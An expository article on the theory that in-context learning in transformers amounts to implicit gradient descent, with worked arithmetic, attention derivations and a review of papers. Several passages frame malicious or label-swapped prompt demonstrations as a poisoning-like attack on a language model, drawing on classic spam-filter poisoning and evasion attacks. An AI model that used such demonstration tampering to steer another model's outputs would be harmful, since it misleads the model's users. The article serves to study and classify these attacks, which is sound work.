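# In-context learning as implicit gradient descent, and whether prompt examples count as training data

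## In-context learning, gradient descent and the two kinds of attack

In-context learning is a language model's use of examples in its prompt to perform a task, with no change to the model's stored weights. For example, someone who wants to sort restaurant reviews into good and bad can write a prompt containing a few labeled reviews followed by an unlabeled one. The model usually continues the text with the right label, even though nobody trained it for that particular job.

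Researchers disagree about what happens inside a model when it learns from examples in its prompt. Some hold that the model in effect runs gradient descent, the standard training method of machine learning, on those examples. The disagreement matters for computer security, which has long separated attacks that corrupt a system's training data from attacks that trick a trained system. An attack that slips false examples into a prompt doesn't clearly belong to either category.

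### The parts of a prompt

A short prompt for the review task might look like this:

```
Label each review Positive or Negative.

Review: The soup was cold and the waiter forgot us twice.
Label: Negative

Review: Best dumplings I have had in years.
Label: Positive

Review: Lovely room, kind staff, fair prices.
Label: Positive

Review: We left before dessert and will not be back.
Label:
```

The first line is the instruction. Each of the three labeled reviews is a demonstration, an input paired with its answer. The last review, which has no label yet, is the query.

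*A Survey on In-context Learning* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2023) formalizes this. The context is a set $C = \{I, s(x_1, y_1), \ldots, s(x_k, y_k)\}$, where $I$ is an optional instruction, each $(x_i, y_i)$ is a demonstration, and $s$ is the template that turns the pair into text. The model scores every candidate answer given $C$ and the query $x$, and predicts the one with the highest score. In the restaurant prompt, $k$ is 3 and there are two candidates. The model receives the context and the query as a single input, so it has to infer how the writer of the prompt divided it into parts.

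*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, popularized the term "in-context learning". It compared this approach with fine-tuning, which continues a model's training on labelled examples of one task, typically thousands to hundreds of thousands, and changes the model's weights. GPT-3 was given between 10 and 100 demonstrations in its prompt, with no change to its weights. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, it scored 64.3% with only an instruction, 68.0% with one demonstration and 71.2% with as many as would fit. The last score was a record at the time for models answering without reference documents, including fine-tuned models.

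Brown and colleagues used the term "in-context learning" for instructions as well as examples, and *Nested Learning* (2025) applies it more broadly, to any way a model adapts to its context. The narrower sense, which covers only examples, matters most for the question of attacks, because an input paired with its answer, unlike an instruction, has the form of a training example.

Demonstrations are still common practice with current models. OpenAI's *prompt engineering* guide, written for GPT-6 Astra, recommends them as an alternative to fine-tuning, and its sample prompt labels product reviews much as the one above labels restaurants. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* calls examples "one of the most reliable ways to steer" the format and tone of a model's output. It also advises developers to wrap each example in tags, which are themselves text in the prompt, so that the model can tell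 examples from instructions.

### Weights, loss and one step of gradient descent

A neural network's weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that the trained network uses to process inputs. GPT-3 has 175 billion of them. Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021) point out in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* that a standard network's weights stay fixed after training, while its activations (the intermediate results of the computation) change with every input. Demonstrations in a prompt therefore change the activations but not the weights.

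Training needs a measure of how wrong the model is, which researchers call the loss. von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, work with about the simplest model there is, $y = Wx$, which multiplies an input $x$ by a matrix of weights $W$. For $N$ training examples $(x_i, y_i)$ the loss is half the average squared error:

$$L(W) = \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert W x_i - y_i \rVert^2$$

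Gradient descent lowers the loss by repeatedly moving the weights a little in the direction in which the loss falls fastest. One step changes them by

$$\Delta W = -\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e_i\,x_i^{T}, \qquad e_i = W x_i - y_i$$

where $\eta$, the learning rate, sets the size of the step and $e_i$ is the model's error on example $i$. The sum has one term per example, and each term is that example's error multiplied by its input. Divided by $N$, the sum is the gradient of the loss.

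A model with a single weight shows the arithmetic. The two training examples, $(1, 2)$ and $(2, 4)$, follow the rule "double the input". The weight starts at $W = 0$, with $\eta = 0.2$. The model predicts 0 for both examples, so the errors are $-2$ and $-4$ and the loss is 5. The gradient is $\frac{1}{2}(-2 \cdot 1 - 4 \cdot 2) = -5$, so the first step raises the weight from 0 to 1 and the loss drops to 1.25. For a new input of 3, where the right answer is 6, the prediction rises from 0 to 3. A second step raises the weight to 1.5, and further steps bring it closer to 2.

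Now suppose that an attacker changes the second example to $(2, -4)$. The same first step moves the weight from 0 to $-0.6$, and the prediction for the new input becomes $-1.8$. This is a small example of data poisoning, because the attacker changed the prediction without touching the new input.

Training a language model works the same way on a much larger scale. The loss measures how badly the model predicts the next piece of text, and practitioners use refined versions of the gradient descent step.

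### Attention, with and without the softmax

Nearly all the work on how in-context learning happens concerns the transformer. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced this network design, and most language models still use it in some form. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers. Information passes between tokens in the attention layers, so they are the natural place to look for how the demonstrations affect the query.

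An attention layer computes three further vectors from each token by multiplying it with three stored weight matrices. These are a key, a value and a query vector. (Every token has a query vector, including those in the demonstrations, so the term has nothing to do with the query at the end of a prompt.) To update a token, the layer compares that token's query vector with the keys of the tokens it may draw on, turns the results into shares, and adds up the values in those proportions:

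$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q, K, V) = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

Here $Q$, $K$ and $V$ hold the query, key and value vectors, and $d_k$ is the number of entries in each key. The comparison is a dot product, which is large when two vectors point the same way. The softmax raises $e$ to the power of each result and divides by the total, so the shares are positive and sum to 1. Vaswani and colleagues call these shares weights, but the layer computes them afresh for each input, and they are not among the stored weights that training fixed.

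Linear attention is the same layer without the softmax step. The effect is easiest to see with one-number vectors. Let two earlier tokens have keys 1 and 2 and values 2 and 4, and let the current token have the query vector 3. The dot products are 3 and 6. With the softmax, these become shares of about 5% and 95%, and the output is about 3.9. No query vector could push it outside the range from 2 to 4, because the output is always an average of the values. Without the softmax, the raw products multiply the values directly, and the output is $2 \cdot 3 + 4 \cdot 6 = 30$. Doubling the query vector would double it. (Some versions divide by the number of tokens: *Learning to (Learn at Test Time)* (2023), for instance, replaces the softmax with a plain mean.)

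What makes the simplification so useful to theorists is that the sum can now be regrouped. Schlag and colleagues write the output of the layer for a query vector $q$ as

$$V(K^{T}q) = (VK^{T})\,q = Wq, \qquad W = \sum_{j} v_j k_j^{T}$$

In the example, $W$ is $2 \cdot 1 + 4 \cdot 2 = 10$, and $10 \cdot 3$ is again 30. The layer can combine all the earlier tokens into one matrix before the query vector is available, then apply that matrix to it. A layer with softmax can't do this, because each token's share depends on the query vector and all the other keys.

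Schlag and colleagues call $W$ a matrix of fast weights, after Schmidhuber's idea from the early 1990s that one network with slow, trained weights could write the weights of another on the fly. The prompt text produces a matrix that acts on the query as a weight matrix would, and the claim that transformers learn from demonstrations by gradient descent builds on this. Most of the proofs in this literature assume linear attention. Von Oswald and colleagues call omitting the softmax their "first (and only) departure from the standard model" when they set up their layer.

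That was also a good reason to doubt that the proofs told us much about deployed systems, but it has recently become a weaker one. Softmax attention compares every token with every other, so the computation it needs grows with the square of the text's length, while linear attention's grows only in proportion to the length. Developers of models that read very long inputs therefore use linear attention in many of the layers. *SpectralShift* (2026) lists MiniMax-01, Nemotron-H, Qwen3.5 and Kimi Linear among the models that mix the two kinds. In Qwen3.5, three layers of a linear type precede each full softmax layer, according to *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026).

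These production layers are more elaborate than the bare version in the proofs. A fixed-size matrix can hold only so many key-value pairs before they interfere with each other. Schlag and colleagues therefore proposed a layer that looks up the value stored under a key and corrects it towards the new one, whereas the bare version just adds the new one. The linear layers in Qwen3.5 and Kimi Linear derive from that rule. Both models also still have softmax layers, and in Qwen3.5 every fourth layer uses softmax attention.

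### Attacks on training and attacks on a finished model

The security vocabulary is older than the research on in-context learning. In *The security of machine learning*, Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010) had in mind spam filters, virus detectors and intrusion detectors, which learn from data to separate harmful items from harmless ones while somebody is trying to make them fail. They classified attacks on these systems along three axes.

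The relevant axis is influence, which separates causative attacks from exploratory ones. In a causative attack, the attacker controls some of the data the system learns from. In an exploratory attack, the attacker doesn't influence training but exploits mistakes the trained system already makes. Causative attacks are now usually called poisoning. The main exploratory attack is evasion, in which the attacker alters the item to be judged so that the trained system misjudges it.

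The security violation axis separates integrity attacks, which get harmful items past the filter, from availability attacks, which make the filter block so much harmless material that it becomes useless. The specificity axis runs from targeted attacks on one item to indiscriminate attacks on a broad class of items. The three axes are independent, so a causative attack, for example, can be either targeted or indiscriminate, and there are eight combinations in all.

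Barreno and colleagues also wrote the two kinds of influence down as games between a defender and an attacker. In the exploratory game, play goes as follows:

1. The defender chooses a learning procedure $H$, which takes a set of labelled examples and returns a classifier.
2. The attacker chooses a procedure $A_E$ for producing the data that the classifier will have to judge.
3. A training set $X$ comes from a distribution $P_T$, over which the attacker has no control.
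4. Training yields the classifier $f = H(X)$.
5. The attacker's procedure yields a distribution $P_E = A_E(X, f)$, and the evaluation set $E$ comes from that distribution.
6. The classifier judges $E$, and each side adds up what the mistakes cost it or gained it.

In this game, the attacker $A_E$ may know both $X$ and $f$ completely, which is the worst case for the defender. In many real cases, the attacker can at least send test items to the classifier and observe the results. But $f$ is already fixed when the attacker's data arrive.

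In the causative game, the attacker chooses both $A_E$ and a procedure $A_T$ that shapes the training distribution, so $P_T$ now comes wholly or partly from the attacker. The game then proceeds as before, with a training set $X$ drawn from $P_T$, a classifier $f = H(X)$ and an evaluation set $E$, but the attacker can now influence $f$ through the training data. Depending on the setting, the attacker's control ranges from freely choosing some fraction of the examples to slightly biasing how the defender collects them.

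The definition of $H$ is deliberately loose. Barreno and colleagues mostly have in mind procedures that minimise a loss, such as gradient descent, but they allow "any method of selecting a hypothesis", where a hypothesis is a candidate classifier. They also allow a classifier to alternate between classifying inputs and retraining. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011), a follow-up with several of the same authors, treats periodic retraining as the typical case.

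### One spam filter, attacked both ways

Suppose a spammer wants to advertise watches with the line "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" and the target's filter looks only at which words a message contains. In the causative version of the attack, the spammer first sends an innocent message with the same words in a different order. Barreno and colleagues suggest "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" When the filter retrains on recent mail, including this message, it learns to associate those words with legitimate mail, and the real advertisement then gets through. The attack fails if the advertisement goes out before the filter has retrained.

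In the exploratory version, the spammer leaves the filter as it is and rewrites the advertisement. The spammer can swap in rarer synonyms for words that the filter associates with spam, or pad the message with words common in honest mail. This doesn't require the filter to be retrained, but the spammer has to disguise each new advertisement, and a heavily disguised one may sell fewer watches.

Rewording a message changes how the filter treats that message, whereas poisoning changes $f$ and so also affects mail that the attacker has never seen. Barreno and colleagues demonstrated this on SpamBayes, a real filter, with what they called a dictionary attack. They planted messages containing a wide range of ordinary words, which the filter then learned to treat as signs of spam. With inboxes of about 1,000 training messages, the untampered filter passed 97% of legitimate mail. This fell to 47%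 when they contaminated 1% of the training set, about ten messages, with 90,000 common words from online discussion groups, and to 4.6% in an idealised attack that used every possible word.

They also tested a targeted attack, in which the attacker wants to block one specific message and can guess some of its wording. When the attacker guessed half the words correctly, with the same 1% contamination, the filter classified the target as legitimate only 5.8% of the time.

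With mail, it is usually easy to tell which game the attacker is playing, even though a single message can appear in both. A message belongs to $E$ when the filter classifies it and to $X$ once the filter retrains on it, with a training run between the two.

### Where a demonstration belongs

A demonstration arrives while the model is in use, in the same input as the query, and no training run follows. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) gives the conventional description that deployed models have frozen parameters and do not learn, in the usual machine-learning sense, while they generate text. On that description, a finished $f$ processes the whole prompt, and a malicious demonstration in it is part of $E$.

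But the demonstration is also an input paired with an answer, and it is in the prompt to determine how the model handles another input. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) therefore counts in-context learning as learning during inference, while the model is in use. Von Oswald and colleagues go further and use "training data" and "in-context data" interchangeably. Brown and colleagues chose their terms to leave open whether a model learns a new task from its prompt or only recognises one from its training.

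Suppose an attacker swaps the labels on the three demonstrations in the restaurant prompt but changes neither the model's weights nor the review it has to classify. If the model now classifies that review as positive, the attack has had roughly the same effect as the planted mail had on the filter, but through the input and after training has ended.

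## The case that transformers learn from demonstrations by gradient descent

If a transformer runs gradient descent on its demonstrations, then swapping the labels in the restaurant prompt works much like corrupting a training set. Von Oswald and colleagues made the best-known case that transformers do run gradient descent on their demonstrations. They propose that ordinary training to predict the next item of a sequence also produces a second, much faster kind of learning, which happens while the transformer processes a single prompt. This learning amounts to gradient descent on a loss built from the examples in that prompt.

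AI safety researchers call a trained system that itself performs optimisation a mesa-optimiser, a term von Oswald and colleagues apply to their transformers. From the outside, such a system looks like any other learning algorithm. As Zhang, Frei and Bartlett note in *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* (2023), it takes in a set of examples and returns predictions for new inputs, as does ordinary least squares, the standard way to fit a line to data. Unlike least squares, which people designed, the transformer's procedure came from training on many prompts.

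### One attention layer as one gradient step

Take a prompt with the three demonstrations $(1, 2)$, $(2, 4)$ and $(3, 6)$ and the query 2. The rule is again "double the input", so the right answer is 4. Gradient descent on the model $y = Wx$, starting from $W = 0$ with a learning rate of 0.2, begins with errors of $-2$, $-4$ and $-6$. One step changes the weight by

$$\Delta W = -\frac{0.2}{3}\,(-2 \cdot 1 - 4 \cdot 2 - 6 \cdot 3) = \frac{0.2}{3}\cdot 28 \approx 1.867$$

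and the updated model's answer to the query is twice that, or about 3.733.

Von Oswald and colleagues found a way to set the weights of a single linear attention layer so that it gives the same answer. They put each demonstration into one token, $e_j = (x_j, y_j)$, with the input in one slot and the answer in the other. The query's token holds its input $x$ and, in the answer slot, $-W_0 x$, where $W_0$ is the weight matrix from which gradient descent starts. (With $W_0 = 0$, as here, that is just a zero.) The layer updates every token by

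$$e_j \leftarrow e_j + P\sum_{i=1}^{N} v_i\,(k_i^{T} q_j)$$

where $k_i$, $v_i$ and $q_j$ are the key, value and query vectors and the sum runs over the $N$ demonstrations. $P$ is a fourth stored matrix, the projection, which the layer applies to its output before adding it to the token. The construction sets the four matrices to

$$W_K = W_Q = \begin{pmatrix} I & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_V = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ W_0 & -I \end{pmatrix}, \qquad P = \frac{\eta}{N}\, I$$

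where $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. The key and query matrices keep a token's input and drop its answer. The value matrix computes $W_0 x_i - y_i$, the starting model's error on demonstration $i$, and puts it in the answer slot. The projection multiplies the result by $\eta/N$. So the inputs stay as they were, and the answer slot of token $j$ becomes

$$y_j + \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(W_0 x_i - y_i)\,x_i^{T}x_j \;=\; y_j - \Delta W x_j$$

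because the sum, apart from the final $x_j$ and the sign, is the formula for one gradient step. In the query's token, the answer slot goes from $-W_0 x$ to $-(W_0 + \Delta W)x$. Flipping the sign, which a final matrix can do, gives the prediction of a model that has taken one gradient step on the demonstrations. This is Proposition 1 of the paper.

For the three demonstrations and the query 2, the layer computes:

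| Demonstration | Value (error at $W_0 = 0$) | Key times query vector | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(1, 2)$ | $-2$ | $1 \cdot 2 = 2$ | $-4$ |
| $(2, 4)$ | $-4$ | $2 \cdot 2 = 4$ | $-16$ |
| $(3, 6)$ | $-6$ | $3 \cdot 2 = 6$ | $-36$ |

The products add up to $-56$. Multiplying by $0.2/3$ and flipping the sign gives 3.733, the same answer as before. The two calculations agree because of the regrouping that turned linear attention into a matrix of fast weights.

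The new weight, 1.867, appears nowhere in the table. The change to it is an implicit weight update, which would have the same effect as the prompt but which the network never computes or stores. The layer instead changes the data, including the demonstrations. Their answers shrink from 2, 4 and 6 to about 0.133, 0.267 and 0.4, which are the parts that the first step left unexplained. A second layer with the same matrices works on these remainders and adds 0.249 to the answer, bringing it to 3.982. Two steps of gradient descent give the same answer, with a weight of 1.991. In general, $K$ such layers perform $K$ steps of gradient descent.

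A single layer is weak evidence for gradient descent in any interesting sense. When $W_0$ is zero, the errors are the answers with the sign flipped, so the layer adds up the known answers and gives more weight to demonstrations whose inputs resemble the query. Statisticians have known this method since the 1960s as kernel smoothing. Von Oswald and colleagues point out the equivalence but attribute it to looking at one layer in isolation. Successive layers repeatedly correct the remaining error, which a similarity-weighted sum doesn't do.

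The commenter nostalgebraist raised a different reservation on the Alignment Forum, under the post *paper transformers learn in context by gradient descent*. The formula for the squared-error gradient is built into the layer's weights, so the same layer couldn't be used to minimise a different loss. On this view, such layers don't contain a general optimiser and merely "happen to coincide with the gradient step for L2 loss" (squared error). That seems right, and it counts against calling the network an optimiser. But training data would still shape the answer in the way that gradient descent prescribes, whether or not the network could have minimised something else.

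### What training finds

The construction only shows that suitable weights exist. To test whether training produces them, von Oswald and colleagues trained single linear attention layers on random regression problems. For each prompt, they drew a new random linear rule and ten inputs, each consisting of ten numbers drawn uniformly between $-1$ and 1, and computed the answers from the rule without noise. Every training step used 2,048 fresh prompts, so problems almost never repeated. The training loss was the squared error on the query alone.

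The trained layer and the constructed one, whose learning rate had been tuned on 10,000 problems, gave nearly identical predictions on another 10,000. Their predictions also responded in nearly the same way to small changes in the query.

Two different algorithms can produce the same outputs, so the group also compared the trained weights with the constructed ones. Only certain products of the four matrices affect the output, so the matrices can be rescaled relative to each other without changing it. After correcting for this rescaling, the group could see by eye that the two sets of weights matched. They also averaged the two sets, and the resulting layer had the same loss as either original.

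The two layers also failed in the same way. When the inputs were larger than any in training, the errors of both grew at the same rate. When the group applied either layer repeatedly, which neither had been set up for, both diverged. Scaling each update down to 75% stopped the divergence in both, and their losses then fell together for 50 repetitions. These shared failures would be hard to explain if the trained layer had learned an unrelated method.

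Models this small are easy to inspect, and researchers have since used them to study malicious demonstrations too.

### Deeper networks do better than plain gradient descent

With more than one layer, the match with ordinary gradient descent broke down because the transformers were too good. A network that applied one trained layer twice had a lower loss than two steps of gradient descent with a tuned learning rate. Von Oswald and colleagues could account for this with a variant they named GD++, in which each layer also transforms the inputs:

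$$x_j \leftarrow (I - \gamma XX^{T})\,x_j$$

Here $X$ holds the inputs of all the demonstrations, and $\gamma$ is a single number to tune.

The transformation helps because the loss usually curves steeply in some directions and gently in others. The learning rate has to be small enough for the steepest direction, which makes progress slow along the gentle ones. In prompts with 25 demonstrations, the curvature ranged from about 0.1 to 7.7 across the paper's problems, a ratio of about 80. GD++ turns a curvature of $\lambda$ into $\lambda(1 - \gamma\lambda)^2$. With $\gamma = 0.099$, the value read off a trained network, the ratio falls to about 16, so one learning rate suits all directions much better.

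GD++ also described a network with five separately trained layers, provided that each layer had its own learning rate and its own $\gamma$. Having ten numbers to fit makes the comparison easier to pass. The evidence from the weights was also weaker, since averaging trained and constructed weights now worked only in some training runs. A network with twelve layers, several attention heads (parallel copies of the attention step) and the usual processing between layers also behaved much like GD++. The claim for deep networks is therefore that they use some gradient-based method, and the evidence is mostly that their outputs agree with those of GD++.

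Ekin Akyürek and colleagues tested the same hypothesis in parallel, in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* (2022). They also worked out weights that make a transformer perform gradient descent, though von Oswald and colleagues note that this construction needs several layers for a single step. Akyürek and colleagues then trained transformers on linear problems and compared their outputs with those of textbook methods. Which method matched best depended on the depth of the network and the noise in the data. The shallowest networks resembled a single step of gradient descent. Larger ones came closer to least squares or to ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large weights. With enough width and depth, the predictions approached the best that any method could make from the given data.

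Telling these methods apart takes more than one prompt. On the three demonstrations above, ridge regression with a penalty of 1 gives a weight of $28/(14 + 1)$, or 1.867, the same as the gradient step. With a fourth demonstration, $(4, 8)$, ridge regression gives 1.935, while one gradient step with the same learning rate overshoots to 3.

The drift towards least squares in larger networks is compatible with the gradient-descent account, since gradient descent also converges to the least-squares solution if it runs for long enough. Agreement on the final answer is therefore weak evidence about how the network reached it. Akyürek and colleagues offered some preliminary evidence from inside the network, where they could decode the weight vector of the fitted linear model from the late layers' activations.

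### Why gradient descent is the best a single layer can do

In 2023 several groups proved that the weights von Oswald and colleagues had found by experiment are the best possible ones for the task. Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma (2023), in *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner*, considered one layer of linear attention and prompts with noisy answers. They drew the inputs and the hidden linear rule from standard Gaussian distributions (bell curves with the same spread in every direction). Any setting of the weights that minimises the expected squared error on the query, they showed, gives the output

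$$\hat{y} = \eta \sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i\, x_i^{T} x_{n+1}$$

for a particular learning rate $\eta$. This is one step of gradient descent from zero. (Their $\eta$ absorbs the division by the number of demonstrations.)

The proof also shows why gradient descent minimizes the layer's expected loss. For these data the ideal predictor is ridge regression, and the loss equals a constant plus the average squared distance between the layer's implicit weights and the ridge regression weights. Ridge regression requires inverting a matrix built from all the inputs. A single linear attention layer can't do this because it can only add up products of its inputs, and the closest it can get is a suitably scaled gradient step.

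So gradient descent is optimal here in large part because the layer can do so little. Mahankali and colleagues found a further sign of this when they replaced the hidden linear rule with a nonlinear one, such as a random neural network. Under mild conditions, the best single layer still performed a gradient step for *linear* regression.

Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, allowed inputs that vary more in some directions than in others. The best layer then performs a preconditioned step: it multiplies the gradient by a fixed matrix that lengthens the step in directions where the inputs vary little. Training builds this matrix into the stored weights, so it reflects the typical prompt and not the one at hand. For inputs with equal spread, the formula reduces to a plain gradient step with a learning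 rate of

$$\eta = \frac{n}{n + d + 1}$$

where $n$ is the number of demonstrations and $d$ the number of entries in each input. Ten demonstrations of ten numbers each give about 0.48. The fewer the demonstrations, the smaller the step, which is sensible because a small sample is a less reliable guide.

Zhang, Frei and Bartlett proved that training can reach the best weights for one linear layer if it takes infinitely small steps. For deeper networks the results are much weaker. Ahn and colleagues identified the best weights for two layers, but only after forcing most entries of the matrices to zero and requiring the rest to be symmetric. For more layers, they proved that some weights that perform preconditioned gradient descent, or a generalised GD++, come arbitrarily close to being critical points, where the loss is flat and training might stop. There may be other critical points where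 the weights do something else. In the group's experiments, three-layer networks did converge to the predicted weights, with a loss near zero.

The proofs for linear attention, with their conditions, are these:

| Source | Network | Data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| von Oswald and colleagues | One linear layer | Any numerical demonstrations | Some weights give exactly one gradient step |
| Mahankali and colleagues | One linear layer | Standard Gaussian inputs, linear rule, noise | All optimal weights give one gradient step |
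| Ahn and colleagues | One linear layer | Gaussian inputs with any spread, linear rule, no noise | Optimal weights give one preconditioned step |
| *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* | One linear layer | Gaussian inputs, linear rule | Training with infinitely small steps reaches the optimum |
| Ahn and colleagues | Two linear layers, restricted weights | Standard Gaussian inputs, linear rule, no noise | Optimal weights give two steps, with a separate step size for each coordinate |
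| Ahn and colleagues | Any number of linear layers, restricted weights | Gaussian inputs, with a rule scaled to match their spread | Preconditioned descent comes arbitrarily close to a critical point |

"Optimal" always refers to one training objective, the squared error on the query averaged over random prompts of the kind listed.

After small changes to the network, the optimal weights may no longer implement a familiar method. *Context Collapse* (Ott, 2025), a master's thesis at the Technical University of Munich, studies two linear layers that share weights, with inputs of two numbers each. With fewer than 15 demonstrations, the optimal weights only rescale the gradient. With 15 or more, they also rotate it, so the network no longer moves in the direction of steepest descent, even after rescaling.

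### Softmax attention and classification

Theorists still drop the softmax for convenience, as *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* did in November 2026. With the softmax included, the original result holds only roughly. Von Oswald and colleagues found that a single softmax layer couldn't match one gradient step on their regression problems. Two attention heads came much closer but still left a gap, because one head can subtract most, but not all, of the distortion that the softmax introduces in the other.

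Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh (2025), in *Softmax > Linear*, got a cleaner result by changing the task. Language models choose among a fixed set of tokens, so a problem with a fixed set of classes is closer to their work than one with numerical answers. The loss is then cross-entropy, which is high when the model gives the right class a low probability. One step of gradient descent from zero, in a version that compares inputs through a kernel (a measure of similarity), predicts

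$$\hat{y} = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i\, e^{-\lVert x_i - x\rVert^2 / 2\sigma^2}\right)$$

where $x$ is the query, each $y_i$ is a vector with a 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere, and $\sigma$ sets how quickly similarity falls off with distance. If all inputs have length 1, the exponential is proportional to $e^{x_i^{T}x/\sigma^2}$, and softmax attention computes exactly such terms.

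Softmax attention also divides each demonstration's weight by the sum of the weights. Dragutinović and colleagues treat this division as part of the learning rate, which then varies from prompt to prompt and is smaller when many demonstrations lie close to the query. They call this their main departure from standard kernel gradient descent. It is a considerable one, because the learning rate in ordinary training can't depend on a test input that hasn't arrived yet.

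To see what a network would learn in training, they gave a one-layer softmax network problems with five classes and 100 demonstrations. Its predictions closely matched those of the adaptive kernel step, prompt by prompt. But in some training runs, the network learned to do the reverse. It identified the demonstrations *least* like the query and ruled out their labels. The paper proves only that a softmax layer can perform the step; the match is an experimental finding. It leaves networks with several layers as an open question.

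Zhang and Cao (2026), in *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent*, extended the theory to many softmax layers. They studied problems in which a linear rule separates two classes, using a loss that grows exponentially as an example moves to the wrong side. Dividing the gradient of this loss by the loss itself gives an average of the demonstrations weighted by softmax. A softmax layer can therefore perform this normalised step exactly, and $L$ layers can perform $L$ steps. In this construction, one token holds the weight vector and each layer updates it, so the vector is no longer implicit.

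They also proved that training finds the right weights for one layer, which they then apply repeatedly. But in that proof the layer is trained to match the result of a gradient step rather than the correct answer to a query, so it is less surprising that it learns to perform gradient descent. Still, the layer learned the normalised version, even though its training targets came from the plain one.

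### From pairs of numbers to text

In a real prompt, an input and its answer occupy separate tokens. In the restaurant prompt, dozens of tokens separate the start of a review from its label. Von Oswald and colleagues showed that an extra attention layer can solve a simple version of this problem by copying each answer into the token of the input before it. When they trained a two-layer network on alternating inputs and answers, its loss matched one step of gradient descent rather than two, which is consistent with one layer copying the answers and the other taking the gradient step. Just before the loss dropped, the first layer's output became sensitive to the neighbouring token. Training took about ten times as long as it did with each input and answer merged into one token, and it failed unless the first layer had a softmax.

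Real tasks don't follow linear rules either. But the small neural networks between a transformer's attention layers, called multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), can turn an input into features on which a linear rule works. Attention then performs gradient descent on those features. The group tested this on sine waves of varying height and phase, with ten demonstrations each. The trained transformer closely matched a network whose last layer had taken one gradient step on the same demonstrations.

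*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, presents the gradient step and its preconditioned form as standard results. It explains that researchers focus on linear regression because the right answers are known there, so they can ask exactly which algorithm a trained transformer emulates.

Von Oswald and colleagues hypothesized that in-context learning in language models arises through similar mechanisms, but they expected their findings "to only explain a limited part of a complex process" and allowed that many other mechanisms might contribute. Johannes von Oswald, the first author, was even more cautious in the discussion of *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*. He agreed that the group had explained the inner workings only of attention-only transformers, and only on the simple problems they studied. All of these networks had also been trained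 only on sequences of demonstrations, which critics consider the main weakness of the case.

A follow-up from the same group, *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (2023), extended the work to ordinary text. The researchers trained small language models on the Pile, a large public text collection, after replacing some attention layers with layers designed to solve a regression problem over the context. These models predicted text better than versions with linear attention. With two layers they essentially matched ordinary softmax transformers, and with four they came close. The group took this as a hint that ordinary transformers might do something similar, but called the results "not sufficient to make claims on whether mesa-optimization is occurring within standard Transformers". A layer designed to solve regression problems can predict text well even if ordinary attention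 layers don't solve such problems.

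## The broader claim that any prompt acts as a change of weights

The proofs about linear attention concern small networks trained only on demonstrations. *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?* (Dai, Sun and colleagues, 2022) makes a bolder claim about language models pretrained on ordinary text. It argues that the demonstrations in a prompt in effect fine-tune the language model itself, not just a small linear model that it simulates.

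In 2025 researchers at Google proved the more general result that, for any prompt, some change to the model's weights would have had the same effect on its next token. The theorem is correct and applies to real models, but we can conclude much less about learning from it than it first seems.

### Demonstrations as fine-tuning

Dai and colleagues consider one attention layer as it processes the last token of a prompt. Let $X'$ hold the vectors of the demonstration tokens and $X$ those of the other tokens, which belong to the query. Without the softmax, the layer's output for a query vector $q$ splits into two parts:

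$$W_V X (W_K X)^T q + W_V X' (W_K X')^T q = (W_{ZSL} + \Delta W_{ICL})\,q$$

$W_{ZSL}$ is the matrix that the layer would apply if the prompt had no demonstrations (ZSL stands for "zero-shot learning"). The demonstrations add

$$\Delta W_{ICL} = \sum_i (W_V x'_i)(W_K x'_i)^T$$

with one term per demonstration token. A gradient step on a linear model also adds a sum of products, each an error multiplied by an input. Dai and colleagues therefore treat the value vectors $W_V x'_i$ as if they were errors, and call them "meta-gradients".

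This is the same regrouping used for fast weights, and it works for any tokens. The value vectors here are errors only by analogy, whereas in von Oswald and colleagues' construction they were the actual errors on the demonstrations, because the group had chosen matrices that compute them. The same algebra would hold if the prompt contained a shopping list or if the network had random weights. Dai and colleagues also acknowledge that standard attention, with its softmax, may work in a more complex way. Their claim therefore has to be supported by experiments.

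The researchers used two GPT-style models, with 1.3 and 2.7 billion weights, and six text classification datasets, mostly about sentiment. They put up to 32 demonstrations in the prompt. Separately, they fine-tuned the model on the same examples, in the same order, in a single pass. They changed only the matrices that compute keys and values, because demonstrations affect these most directly.

Both methods helped, but by different amounts. The smaller model's accuracy, averaged over the six datasets, was 55% with no examples, 64% after fine-tuning and 76% with demonstrations in the prompt. (The group picked the best of seven random sets of demonstrations by how well they worked in the prompt, which may have widened the gap.)

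The group then measured how alike the two methods were in other respects:

| Measure | 1.3 billion | 2.7 billion | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of fine-tuning's corrections that demonstrations also made | 85.6% | 89.4% | none |
| Similarity of the changes to attention outputs | 0.186 | 0.225 | about 0 for random changes |
| Similarity of attention within the query to that of the fine-tuned model | 0.442 | 0.434 | 0.338 and 0.355 for the model before fine-tuning |
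| Agreement on which demonstration tokens matter most | 0.193 | 0.214 | about 0 for random attention |

The second and third measures are cosine similarities, which are 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. The fourth is a rank correlation, which has a similar scale.

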